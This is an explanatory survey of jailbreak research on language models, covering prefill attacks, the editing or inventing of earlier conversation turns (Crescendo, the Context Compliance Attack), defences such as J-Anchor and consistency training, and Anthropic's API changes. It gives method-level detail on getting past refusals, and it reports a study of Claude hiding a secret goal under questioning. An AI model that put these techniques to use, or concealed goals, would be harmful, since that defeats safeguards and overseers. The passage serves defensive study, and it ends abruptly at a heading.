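A model processes a prefilled opening the same way as one it generated, so the rest of the reply has the same distribution as if the model had generated that opening itself. Prefilling therefore gives the attacker the same result as resampling until the desired opening appears, without the wait. For a long opening, that wait could be impractical. If a model would choose each of ten tokens with a probability of one in ten, it would produce the whole sequence once in ten billion replies, on average.

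Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Later experiments with prefills largely support this. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the 313 StrongREJECT requests and took one greedy reply to each. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.9% without a prefill to 65.2% with a single fixed opening that agreed to help and began a numbered list. Angell and colleagues needed 10,000 sampled replies per request to reach 74% on the same model and requests, though they used a different judge.

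The same study tested a defence called Any-Depth Alignment. After the prefill, it repeats the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model in effect starts its answer again. This cut the rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 65.2% to 1.0%, and on two newer small models from about 80% to zero. The models could evidently still refuse these requests, but were much more likely to do so at the start of a turn than in the middle of an answer.

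Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of refusal in the models' internal states, using the Jacobian lens, which translates the state at each token into words from the model's vocabulary. A refusal signal measured how strongly the state pointed to words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness signal did the same for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal was still above that level. As the model continued the answer, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones.

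This suggests that refusal fades gradually over the length of a prefill instead of disappearing after a fixed number of tokens. Longer prefills worked better, and the share of harmful continuations on Llama-3.1-8B rose to 90.4% when the prefill was 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Few attackers would need to do this, because an uncensored model had to write those 500 tokens first.

### Prefilling compared with plain repetition

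Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI ran the largest test of prefilling, reported in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026). They tested 50 open-weight models on ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they used 23 prefilling strategies with five variants of each, for a total of 115 prefills. An uncensored version of Gemma 3 27B wrote most of the prefills.

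Two automated judges labelled the replies without seeing the prefills. One rated from 0 to 5 how much a reply would help with the harmful task, and the other either flagged the reply or did not. A reply counted as a success only if the first judge gave it at least 4 and the second flagged it.

The researchers also sent every request 115 times with no prefill, to compare prefilling and resampling for the same number of attempts. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded at least once on six large models. The researchers also divided the 115 plain attempts into 23 groups of five, and the first column shows the most successful group.

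| Model | 5 plain attempts | 115 plain attempts | Best strategy, 5 prefills | All strategies, 115 prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

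On each of these models, five prefills using the best strategy for that model beat 115 plain attempts. For Qwen3-Next Instruct, the paper's main text gives the best strategy a success rate of over 90%, but its detailed results give the 87.2% shown here. An attacker would not know in advance which strategy is best for a model, but the strategy with the highest average still succeeded on 73.7% of requests across the six models.

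Plain repetition brought little further success on several of the models. The most successful group of five attempts on Qwen3-Next Instruct got answers to 10 requests, and all 115 attempts got answers to 13. Repetition worked better on older models. On Llama 3.1 405B, the success rate of plain repetition rose from 23.5% with five attempts to 67.0% with 115.

DeepSeek-R1-0528 already answered 83% of requests under plain repetition, but Struppek and colleagues count harmful text in the model's reasoning as a success, even if the final answer is a refusal. When they made the model skip its reasoning, the plain success rate fell to 14.0%, so much of the harmful material had probably been in the reasoning. The rate also depends on the requests. On StrongREJECT, which covers a broader range of harms, 115 plain attempts succeeded on 21.7% of requests.

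The plain results for the smaller Llama models are harder to interpret. The FAR.AI researchers report that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 80.5% of StrongREJECT requests within 115 plain attempts. Angell and colleagues found a rate of 11% after 100 attempts on a subset of the same requests. The two studies used different judges, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the 80.5% is too high, the FAR.AI researchers understate how much prefilling adds on this model.

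Requiring two judges to agree made a large difference. On Qwen3-Next Instruct, the success rate of plain repetition would have been 69.8% using one judge alone and 11.2% using the other. The researchers read some replies themselves and found a few errors in both directions. They did not check whether the instructions in the replies would work. Most of the requests were general questions that needed little reasoning to answer.

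Larger models were generally no safer. Success rates with all strategies were similar across sizes in most model families. In one Qwen family, they rose from 69.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 84.4% for the 235-billion-parameter model.

### Which openings work

Generic agreement to help was one of the weakest strategies in the FAR.AI study, with an average success rate of 19.6% on the six large models, which suggests that refusal depends on more than the first few tokens. Agreement that named the task reached 47.1%. The three best strategies, which averaged between 67% and 74%, imitated a system message approving the request, cited invented research on the topic, or introduced a set of instructions for the model to complete.

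Many recent models can thus still refuse after a few words of agreement, but they do so less often after an opening that already commits the answer to the topic. Prefills with scrambled or broken-up text did poorly, perhaps because they give the model less to continue. Random character changes in the user's prompt, however, work well in best-of-N attacks.

Small changes in layout can matter too. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) tested three simple versions of an opening on 100 harmful requests: a plain sentence, the sentence with added punctuation and a line break, and the sentence as a title. At least one version worked on 22% of requests for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. Trying all three raised the success rate by up to 38 percentage points over the plain sentence alone, so an attacker can combine prefilling with retries. The low rate on Gemma-7B,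 an older model, shows that the simplest prefills do not work everywhere.

### Prefilling a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes its reasoning before the final answer, with markers between the two stages, so an attacker can place a prefill in either stage. Struppek and colleagues mainly placed their prefills at the start of the reasoning. On the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, successful attacks typically produced nearly all the harmful content in the reasoning, often as orderly steps or working code. Many of these models then refused in the final answer.

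These refusals fit the idea that models refuse most readily at the start of a new stage. They help little if the attacker can read the reasoning, as anyone running an open-weight model can. A hosted service that hides the reasoning would keep many of these successes from reaching the user.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was much harder to attack this way. With all 115 prefills placed in its reasoning, 25% of requests succeeded. The model usually explained briefly why it could not help, then refused. But when the researchers supplied an empty reasoning stage and prefilled the final answer, the success rate rose to 100%.

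Skipping the reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B less safe even without a prefilled answer. Under plain repetition, the model answered only one of the 179 requests when it reasoned normally, but 29.6% of them when it did not. Much of its protection seems to come from the reasoning. Skipping the reasoning had the opposite effect on some other models, partly because their reasoning contained the harmful text.

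Skipping the reasoning also made GPT-OSS-120B less capable. It normally solved 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, but almost all of the prefills lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points. This matters less to an attacker who wants memorised facts than to one who needs the model to work something out.

A prefill written for the specific model avoided most of this loss. The researchers noticed that GPT-OSS usually begins its reasoning with a short safety assessment, so they wrote one in the same style with the conclusion that the request was safe. This prefill worked on 92.2% of requests, and the harmful replies averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general strategies. The loss on MATH-500 fell to 4.8 points. The researchers had put little effort into refining the prefill.

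The same approach worked on Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant model in the table. A prefill that imitated the model's own reasoning about harm succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy. Ending the reasoning immediately after the prefill raised the rate to 83.8%. The newest models therefore resist prefills partly because the prefills do not sound like the models' own writing.

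### Training a model to refuse after a prefill

A developer can try to remove the weakness by training the model to refuse partway through an answer. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way with and without a misleading addition to its input, in this case the prefill.

The researchers ran the original model on each harmful request alone and recorded its probabilities for the first token of the reply, which usually favour a refusal. They then gave the model in training the same request with a prefill. At each step of the prefill, they penalised the difference between the model's next-token probabilities and the recorded ones. The model learned to begin a refusal at any point in a harmful answer, as if it had just started to reply.

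The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B on prefills for ClearHarm requests and tested them on 50 request-prefill pairs from a different benchmark, AdvBench. Before training, a prefill increased the share of harmful requests that the model complied with by 52 percentage points on Llama and 36 on Gemma. After training, the increase was zero on both.

Three related methods match the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities, but they did not work on their own. A language model reads from left to right, so its internal states while reading the request are the same whether or not a prefill follows, and matching them gives the model nothing to learn from. One of the methods left Llama at 50 points and raised Gemma to 80.

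Training against other kinds of jailbreak only partly reduced the effect of prefills on Gemma, from 52 points to 34. This was a separate comparison from the one in which Gemma started at 36 points. Models probably need to be trained on examples of prefills to become robust to them.

Llama's general knowledge declined slightly, with its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, falling from 59.4% to 58.6%. But MMLU does not measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests, an obvious risk of training it to refuse in more places. A test of 50 pairs could also miss an increase of a few percentage points. The prefills were not adapted to the new training, and an attacker could write new ones that imitate the trained model's style, as the FAR.AI researchers did for GPT-OSS.

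### Restoring the refusal signal while the model runs

J-Anchor, the defence that Yang and colleagues built from their measurements, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It reads the refusal and harmfulness signals just before the answer begins, when the prefill cannot have affected them yet, and uses them as a reference for the rest of the reply.

1. Decide whether to act. The software expresses each signal in standard deviations above its average for harmless requests. It takes the larger of the two in each of three layers of the model and averages the results. If the average is 0.75 or less, it leaves the model alone.
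2. Set a target. For each direction in the model's internal state that is linked to refusal, the target is ρ × max(R, H), where R and H are the refusal and harmfulness signals before the answer. The researchers chose a ρ of 2 or 3, depending on the model.
3. Correct the shortfall. At each token of the prefill, if the refusal signal is below the target, the software pushes the internal state back towards refusal by the difference. It continues while the model writes, but then only when the signal falls below its original level R.

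If R is 2, H is 1 and ρ is 3, the target is 6. If the prefill has reduced the refusal signal to 0.5, the correction is 5.5 standard deviations.

The table shows the results on StrongREJECT and the share of requests each model refused on OKTest, a benchmark of safe questions that sound dangerous. The short prefill is the fixed opening described earlier.

| Model | Harmful replies, short prefill | Harmful replies, 500-token prefill | Harmless requests refused |
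|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 22.0% → 23.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% | 22.7% → 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% | 11.7% → 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% → 3.8% | 90.7% → 11.5% | 11.0% → 11.7% |

The defence had little effect on mathematics. According to a second judge, scores on two sets of 100 problems changed by no more than three percentage points. However, the same judge found that Gemma made more unnecessary refusals, rejecting 11.7% of OKTest requests, up from 3.0%.

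The researchers also pushed the internal state in random directions to check that the refusal directions mattered. On three of the models, between 34.5% and 49.5% of the short attacks still succeeded. On Gemma, the success rate fell to 0.3%, almost as low as with J-Anchor. Disrupting Gemma seems to be enough to stop the attack, so its results provide little evidence about whether the explanation is correct.

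All the models in this test were small, and the Qwen models ran with their reasoning switched off. The researchers also took only one greedy reply per request. A 1% rate under those conditions could rise considerably with a hundred sampled replies per request, or with prefills written to get around the defence.

### Anthropic stops accepting prefills

Prefilling gave honest developers a convenient way to control the form of a reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping introductory remarks and for producing JSON, a structured format that programs can read. If the developer supplied the opening bracket, Claude output the data without an introduction. In long role-play conversations, starting the reply with a character's name in brackets helped Claude stay in character.

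Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic began releasing in February 2026, do not accept prefills. In the thread *Discourse AI*, a user whose forum bot had worked with Claude 4.5 posted the new error message, which reads in part "the conversation must end with a user message." The developer ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that Anthropic had removed the feature without the usual warning period, during which the old method still works.

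In place of prefilling, Anthropic's migration guide recommends instructions in the prompt or structured outputs, which make a reply follow a format the developer specifies. Neither this advice nor the error message explains why Anthropic removed prefilling. A natural motive would be to close a well-known route for jailbreaks, but there may also have been a technical reason. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's new adaptive thinking mode uses extended reasoning on most queries at the default setting. Prefilling interferes with this process because it fixes the first words of the answer before the model has reasoned.

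Anthropic restricts developers further on later models. Developers can no longer turn off reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5. On both Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, they also can't force the model to call a tool (an outside function such as a search or a database query), which was another way to control how a reply began. If the model chooses to call a tool, developers can still ensure that the call has the right format.

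Structured outputs replace prefilling well for JSON. They are less useful for making a character begin with particular words, because an instruction makes those words likely but does not guarantee them. The change also broke programs whose developers may not have realized they were using prefills. In a forum report titled *Bug*, a user of Google's Antigravity tool described Claude sessions that ran normally for several turns and then failed with the prefill error, after using up 130 credits. The user suspected that the tool had ended the transcript with one of the model's own messages.

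Developers soon wrote workarounds. ProAndMax's software turns the prefill into an instruction telling the model how to start. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes an update to Agno, a framework for building AI agents, that adds a user message to the end of any conversation that finishes with the model's words. The update covers Claude on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

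Neither workaround gives an attacker prefilling back, because the model begins a new reply and has its usual chance to refuse in the first few tokens. However, Agno's method leaves the supplied text in the transcript as an earlier assistant message, and invented earlier messages can also influence what the model does next.

Other companies still offer prefilling. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report that several hosted services allow it, and Struppek and colleagues found support for it in several providers' APIs, but neither paper names the companies. These services can run a filter on finished replies, and a prefill does not switch that filter off.

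### Why removal cannot protect open-weight models

A company can reject prefills sent to its API because its server assembles the text that the model receives. With an open-weight model, the person running it assembles that text. The transcript is ordinary text with markers between the messages, so prefilling means adding a few words after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, has a built-in option for this. If its developers removed the option, a user could restore it with a few lines of code.

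J-Anchor has the same limitation, because it is extra software that acts while the model runs. A hosted service could use it to keep offering prefills more safely, but an attacker with a private copy of the model would leave it out. Consistency training changes the model's parameters, so its protection remains in every downloaded copy until someone alters the parameters again.

People already alter models with a procedure called abliteration, which weakens a model's ability to refuse, and anyone can download abliterated models. The FAR.AI researchers sent each ClearHarm request five times, without a prefill, to abliterated versions of three models. The success rates were 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, close to the rates for all 115 prefills on the original models.

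They also had GPT-5.2 compare the quality of the harmful replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, it rated the prefilled original's reply higher in 86.9% of cases. For the two Qwen models, it rated the abliterated version's reply higher in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases. An attacker who could no longer use prefills on the Qwen models could download the abliterated versions instead and would usually get more detailed answers.

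## Editing earlier messages in a conversation

A prefill sets the start of the model's next answer. An attacker can also change what comes before that answer by deleting a refusal from the conversation or adding a reply the model never gave. Which of these an attacker can do depends on who stores the transcript.

### Who holds the transcript

The client (the program that sends requests to a developer interface) usually supplies the whole conversation history, so it can delete, reword or invent any message, including the assistant's. Companies chose this design because it scales easily, according to Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025).

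In a consumer app, the company usually stores the conversation and lets users edit only their own messages, so users can remove a reply from the model's context but cannot forge one.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the full lyrics of a recent song, the model declines because of copyright, and the user decides to ask for a summary instead. If they ask in a new message, the model also receives the lyrics request and its own refusal. If they edit the original message, the model receives only the request for a summary. The user can still read the refusal on the old branch, but the app does not send that branch to the model.

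Developers also have good reasons to edit earlier messages. In 2025, Anthropic told them that when one of its safety classifiers stopped a reply from Claude, they should remove or update the refused turn before continuing, because otherwise the refusals would go on.

### How a visible refusal affects later replies

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested whether people get more from a model by first making an excessive request that it refuses and then asking for less. The experiment also shows the effect of editing, because a user who edits the refused message into the smaller request is in effect asking for less from the start.

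Jordan wrote 60 small requests, each asking for an opinion on which institution of a given kind deserved a particular criticism. The larger version of each request asked the model to rank every institution of that kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Nine commercial models received each small request ten times under each condition. A reply counted as compliance only if two judge models agreed that the model had complied. The table gives the share of small requests that the models answered.

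| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a refused larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
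| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

Editing the refused message, rather than leaving the refusal in the conversation, would have raised a user's chance of getting an answer from 1.7% to 24.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro but lowered it from 65.8% to 29.3% on Opus 5.

The middle column shows that all nine models complied even less after answering a harmless factual question on the same subject than after a refusal. The drop on Gemini is therefore not specific to the refusal. Editing the first message in a chat may help an attacker simply because it leaves no earlier exchange.

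These requests are mild. The pattern changed when Jordan used requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks, excluding the most harmful ones. Most of these asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. None of the six models became significantly more likely to comply after refusing a larger version of the request, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often than when asked directly. For requests like these, editing the refused message seems to work at least as well for the user as typing a new one after the refusal.

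Whether the models answered depended far more on what the edited message asked for than on whether a refusal was visible. Jordan had 265 refused requests for usable material rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions in all four tries, but the user gets only an explanation, not the instructions or code.

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports a much larger effect in five-turn attacks on six models in several languages. Overall, 54.7% of conversations ended in a successful attack, but only 6.64% of those in which the model had refused the first message did. The first reply was a refusal in 29% of conversations, so the rate for the rest must have been about 74%. The paper attributes the difference to the refusal staying in the transcript. Some of the difference must have another cause, because a model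 is more likely to refuse the most obviously harmful requests at the start and would probably have kept refusing them anyway.

### Crescendo and the retreat after a refusal

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, a jailbreak developed by Microsoft researchers that uses message editing. The attacker starts with an innocent question related to the forbidden subject, then moves towards the real request in small steps, each referring to something the model has just written. When the model refuses a step, the attacker edits that question and resends it, so refusals don't build up in the transcript.

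The researchers first did this by hand, with at most four attempts per task. They used the edit button in ChatGPT and Gemini, and started a new chat in products without one. Across ten tasks and seven systems of the time, they succeeded in all but one of the 70 combinations, although a filter on Gemini's output caught the result in two of them.

An automated version of the Crescendo attack used GPT-4 to write the questions. After a refusal, the program deleted the question from the history it sent to the target model but kept it in its own record, marked as refused. It could do this up to ten times per conversation. On 50 harmful tasks, the attack succeeded in 56.2% of conversations with GPT-4 and 82.6% of those with Gemini Pro, while the best rival method reached 40.0% and 42.4%. With ten conversations per task, Crescendo succeeded at least once on 49 of the tasks with GPT-4 and on all 50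 with Gemini Pro.

Crescendo also defeated circuit breakers, the training method that Hughes and colleagues tested. Circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of several single-prompt attacks to 3.8%. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), an automated scorer still judged 54.2% of automated Crescendo conversations with a model defended this way to be successful. The scorer was not always right, so the researchers also carried out five of the attacks by hand to confirm that they worked.

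None of these results separates the effect of the retreat from that of the gradual approach. But in a small test on Llama 2 70B, using a request about the history of a swear word, Russinovich and colleagues showed that a model's own earlier answers can strongly affect whether it complies. Judging by the probabilities of the reply's first word, the model would comply 36.2% of the time if asked directly, but 99.99% of the time if it had just written a short history of English profanity. In Jordan's experiment, an earlier answer on the same subject had the opposite effect, so the content of the answer and the choice of model must matter a good deal.

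*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses one model to write messages and another to judge how far the target has gone. If an exchange does not raise the judge's risk score, the program usually deletes it from the target's history, while the attacking model keeps a short summary of what it tried and why it failed. The researchers isolated the effect of these deletions by switching off each part of the attack in turn.

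| Failed exchanges deleted from the target's history | What the attacker remembers about them | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A running summary | 51.1% |
| Yes | The judge's explanation of each failure | 48.3% |
| Yes | Nothing | 36.1% |
| No | A running summary | 35.6% |

A task counted as a success if at least one of five conversations, each with up to 20 messages to the target, produced the harmful content. Every version had the same message limit, so extra sampling cannot account for the 15-point gap. Deleting a failed exchange helped only when the attacker remembered it, probably because one without a memory keeps trying similar prompts. A person with an edit button has both advantages, since the app hides the refusal from the model and the person has read it.

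The figures average two tests on older models, one with only 15 tasks, and the program also deleted exchanges that were unhelpful without being refusals. The figures may also overstate how much going back usually matters. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the parts of five multi-turn attacks under equal budgets. It found that the way an attack wrote its prompts explained most of the differences in success, while rules for retrying, rewording and going back gave moderate gains.

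### Inventing earlier replies

In a Crescendo attack, the attacker has to persuade the model to write each step towards the forbidden answer. If the client controls the transcript, the attacker can write those steps instead. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) calls this the Context Compliance Attack. The client sends a history in which the assistant has already discussed a sensitive subject and offered to provide more, and the user's latest message accepts the offer. The model never made that offer, but it often continues as if it had.

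The researchers tried this on 11 tasks, including instructions for weapons and drugs, ransomware, hate speech and explicit sex scenes. They made up to five attempts per task and checked the results by hand. Most successes came on the first attempt. Microsoft lists the outcomes for ten of the tasks. The attack worked on all ten with both Llama 3.1 models, on nine with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on seven with Microsoft's own Phi-4. The two older Llama 2 models refused everything.

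The paper does not report how often the same models would have answered five plain requests, so readers can't tell how much the invented reply added on each task. It may have added very little for the violent story and the rant full of swearing. Repetition alone is much less likely to explain why several models also produced the pipe bomb manual.

An invented conversation can work as an attack even when the attacker can't control the assistant's messages. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) compared making the same harmful request directly, after an invented dialogue with alternating user and assistant turns, and in a single user message containing the same invented background. The dialogue worked best, but the single message still succeeded far more often than the direct request. On average, the single message succeeded 73.5% of the time by the paper's looser measure and 29.0% by its stricter one.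 Much of the effect therefore comes from the content of the invented scenario, which any user can type.

### Invented replies compared with prefills

An invented earlier reply should be a weaker attack than a prefill, because the model can still refuse at the start of its next answer.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) measured the difference on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave the model a secret goal for each of four tasks, such as booking flights only on one airline despite the higher price, and told it not to reveal the goal. After each task, they questioned the model about its aims. They divided each goal into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it appeared in at least half of ten repeated interrogations.

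With no invented text, Claude revealed up to 40% of the details, depending on the task. When the researchers inserted an earlier reply in which Claude admitted to having a secret goal, it revealed up to 71%. When they instead prefilled the current answer with the admission and the first words of a sentence stating the goal, Claude revealed 100% on every task.

The prefill pushed the model harder than the invented reply did, because it began the sentence the researchers wanted completed. An attacker would use a prefill the same way. It worked less well when Claude had a harmless cover story available. The share of true details then fell by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks, and Claude gave the cover story in nearly every interrogation.

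GPT-4.1 revealed nothing, with or without the invented reply. OpenAI's API does not support prefills, so Li and colleagues could not test whether a prefill would have worked. They suggest that Claude was already more inclined to be honest, which made it easier to push into confessing. Their experiment measured confessions, and a model that readily admits to a secret goal may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon. The ranking of the two methods probably carries over to harmful requests better than the percentages do.

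### Chats that Claude can end

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end abusive chats. It developed the feature mainly as part of its exploratory work on AI welfare, in case models turn out to have interests that matter morally. The company says the feature is also relevant to alignment and safeguards, and it may at first appear to limit persistent attackers.

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested how the model responded to harmful requests. It reported that the model strongly preferred not to carry them out, showed signs of apparent distress, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations where it could. These behaviours appeared mostly when users kept pushing after repeated refusals. Claude is supposed to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic also tells it not to end a chat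 if the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

After Claude ends a chat, the user cannot add messages to it but can start a new chat immediately. Anthropic also lets users branch from an earlier message so that they don't lose long-running conversations. For example, someone who has spent weeks on a novel with Claude can return to a point before the argument that ended the chat and continue from there.

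Users can still edit earlier messages after Claude ends a chat, which makes the feature almost useless against jailbreaks. An attacker can go back one message, reword it and continue with everything useful still in the transcript, as in Crescendo. The exception does less harm to the feature's stated purpose. Editing a message from before the abuse began removes the abuse from what the model receives, and if the user becomes abusive again, Claude can end the chat again.

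### Preserved thinking

In 2026, Anthropic began checking whether API customers had changed a conversation's history, but only when the conversation contains Claude's reasoning. The API returns this reasoning as an encrypted thinking block, which the customer's program sends back with the next request so that Claude can build on it.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, under the new rule, each block is valid only after exactly the text that originally preceded it, including the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages. If any of that text has changed, the API returns an error.

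The rule applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. People who use the Claude app or the programming tool Claude Code need not change anything.

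The abuse here is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs, in this case without permission. Claude's reasoning is especially valuable for this, so Anthropic encrypts it. But a customer could edit the conversation before a thinking block and get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic says distillers do this on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts, and that the models they train may gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic does not present the rule as a defence against jailbreaks.

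Developers who need to change the history can tell the API to drop the affected reasoning blocks instead of returning an error. Claude then answers without that reasoning and often has to redo some of it. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which the customer pays for, and recommends the option only as a stopgap.

The developers most affected are those whose programs compress long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary. Anthropic offers its own compression, still in beta, as a replacement. Programs that add or remove tools partway through a conversation, or insert a fresh reminder at each turn, also need rewriting. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, advises customers to replace such reminders with temporary system messages.

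According to Anthropic's technical documentation, a developer who removes a password from the conversation history must also delete every thinking block after the password's first appearance.

An attacker loses much less. Suppose Claude answers four messages and refuses the fifth. The client deletes the fifth exchange and sends a reworded question. The four remaining thinking blocks still follow exactly the same text, so they pass the check. The client can also edit an earlier message, as long as it discards everything after that message, as branching does anyway. The check catches only a client that changes earlier text and keeps the reasoning that came after it.

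Invented replies also remain possible. Customers sometimes switch providers mid-conversation, so the documentation allows them to add a reply from another provider's model as ordinary text at the end of the history. The check itself does not establish who wrote that text.

### Server-held and signed histories

Russinovich and Salem propose two more general remedies. The company can keep the history on its server and accept only new messages from the client. Or it can let the client keep the history but sign it, which means computing a code from the text and a key that only the company has. When the client sends the history back, the server recomputes the code. If the client has changed even one character, the codes won't match and the server can reject the request.

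Storing every customer's conversations can be expensive, so the researchers consider signatures easier to scale. The table shows what a client could still do under each remedy.

| Change | Server-held history | Signed history |
|---|---|---|
| Invent an assistant reply | No | No |
| Describe an invented dialogue in a user message | Yes | Yes |
| Return to an earlier point and reword a message | If the product allows it | Yes, unless the server tracks the latest version |
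| Change the history on a private copy of an open-weight model | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft describes ChatGPT and its own Copilot as not susceptible to the Context Compliance Attack because they store the conversation history on their servers. Storing it there prevents users from inserting invented assistant replies, but the company can still decide which edits to allow. Russinovich and colleagues carried out Crescendo by hand in ChatGPT, among other apps, using its edit button.

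Signatures are weaker in this respect because they show that a conversation is genuine, but not that it is complete. If the server signs the history after each reply, the client has a valid signature for every stage of the conversation. After a refusal, it can return to the last version signed before the refusal and ask again. To prevent this, the server would need to track the latest version, which would give up part of the saving that makes signatures attractive.

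Both remedies would also have to be compulsory. Anthropic has a beta option for keeping API conversations on its servers, intended to make requests smaller and replies start sooner. Developers can still send the full history themselves, so an attacker has no reason to use the option.

If a company made either remedy compulsory, it would block legitimate uses of invented replies, such as showing the model sample answers or importing a conversation from a competitor. It could allow these uses and mark the text as unverified, but it would then need to train the model to treat marked text with more caution. For open-weight models, Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into the model itself. This would substantially change how such models work, and people who can alter a model's parameters could try to remove the check.

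Novikova and colleagues propose that servers also keep a record of refused and abandoned exchanges and make it available to the model or to a separate monitor. This would address the gap that both remedies leave, because a refusal deleted from the conversation would stay in the record. They did not test the idea. The record would include exchanges from many honest users, such as the one who wanted song lyrics and settled for a summary. Jordan's results are a reason to give the record to a monitor instead of the model, since Opus 5 was more than twice as likely to grant a small request when it could see that it had just refused a larger one.

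## Companion apps and self-harm questions

Some companion apps, where users talk to invented characters for company, romance or role-play, allow users to edit the character's messages as well as their own. This lets a user write the model's side of the conversation without an API or technical skill. Some users of these apps are children or in distress, so a harmful reply may hurt the same person who retried.

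### Retrying as part of the product

Chai is an uncensored role-play app with a minimum age of 18. *Chai AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, explains that users can edit a bot's messages or ask for a new one. They can also change a character's personality or the storyline partway through a chat.

Character.AI, a larger rival, calls regenerating a reply a "swipe". The app's filter replaces some replies with a warning, but Gazetteer SF found that one click generated a new reply.

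Retries can also influence what a companion app learns to say. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes experiments on Chai that used a scoring model trained to predict which replies users would find engaging. One version of the training data labelled a reply unsatisfactory if the user had regenerated it and satisfactory otherwise. Other versions used star ratings or whether the user kept talking. The chatbot generated several replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. This approach made conversations up to 70% longer.

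A label based on regeneration doesn't record why the user retried. If people in distress often regenerate replies that suggest calling a helpline, the scoring model will learn to score those replies lower.

The app also resamples before the user presses anything. Suppose it draws four replies, as in one of the experiments, and each has a 1% chance of being harmful. At least one of the four will be harmful 3.9% of the time. If the scoring model always ranks harmful replies highest, the user will see one almost four times as often as without scoring. If it always ranks them lowest, the user will almost never see one. The experiments used a small model from 2021, and Chai may have changed its system since.

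### Character.AI and users under 18

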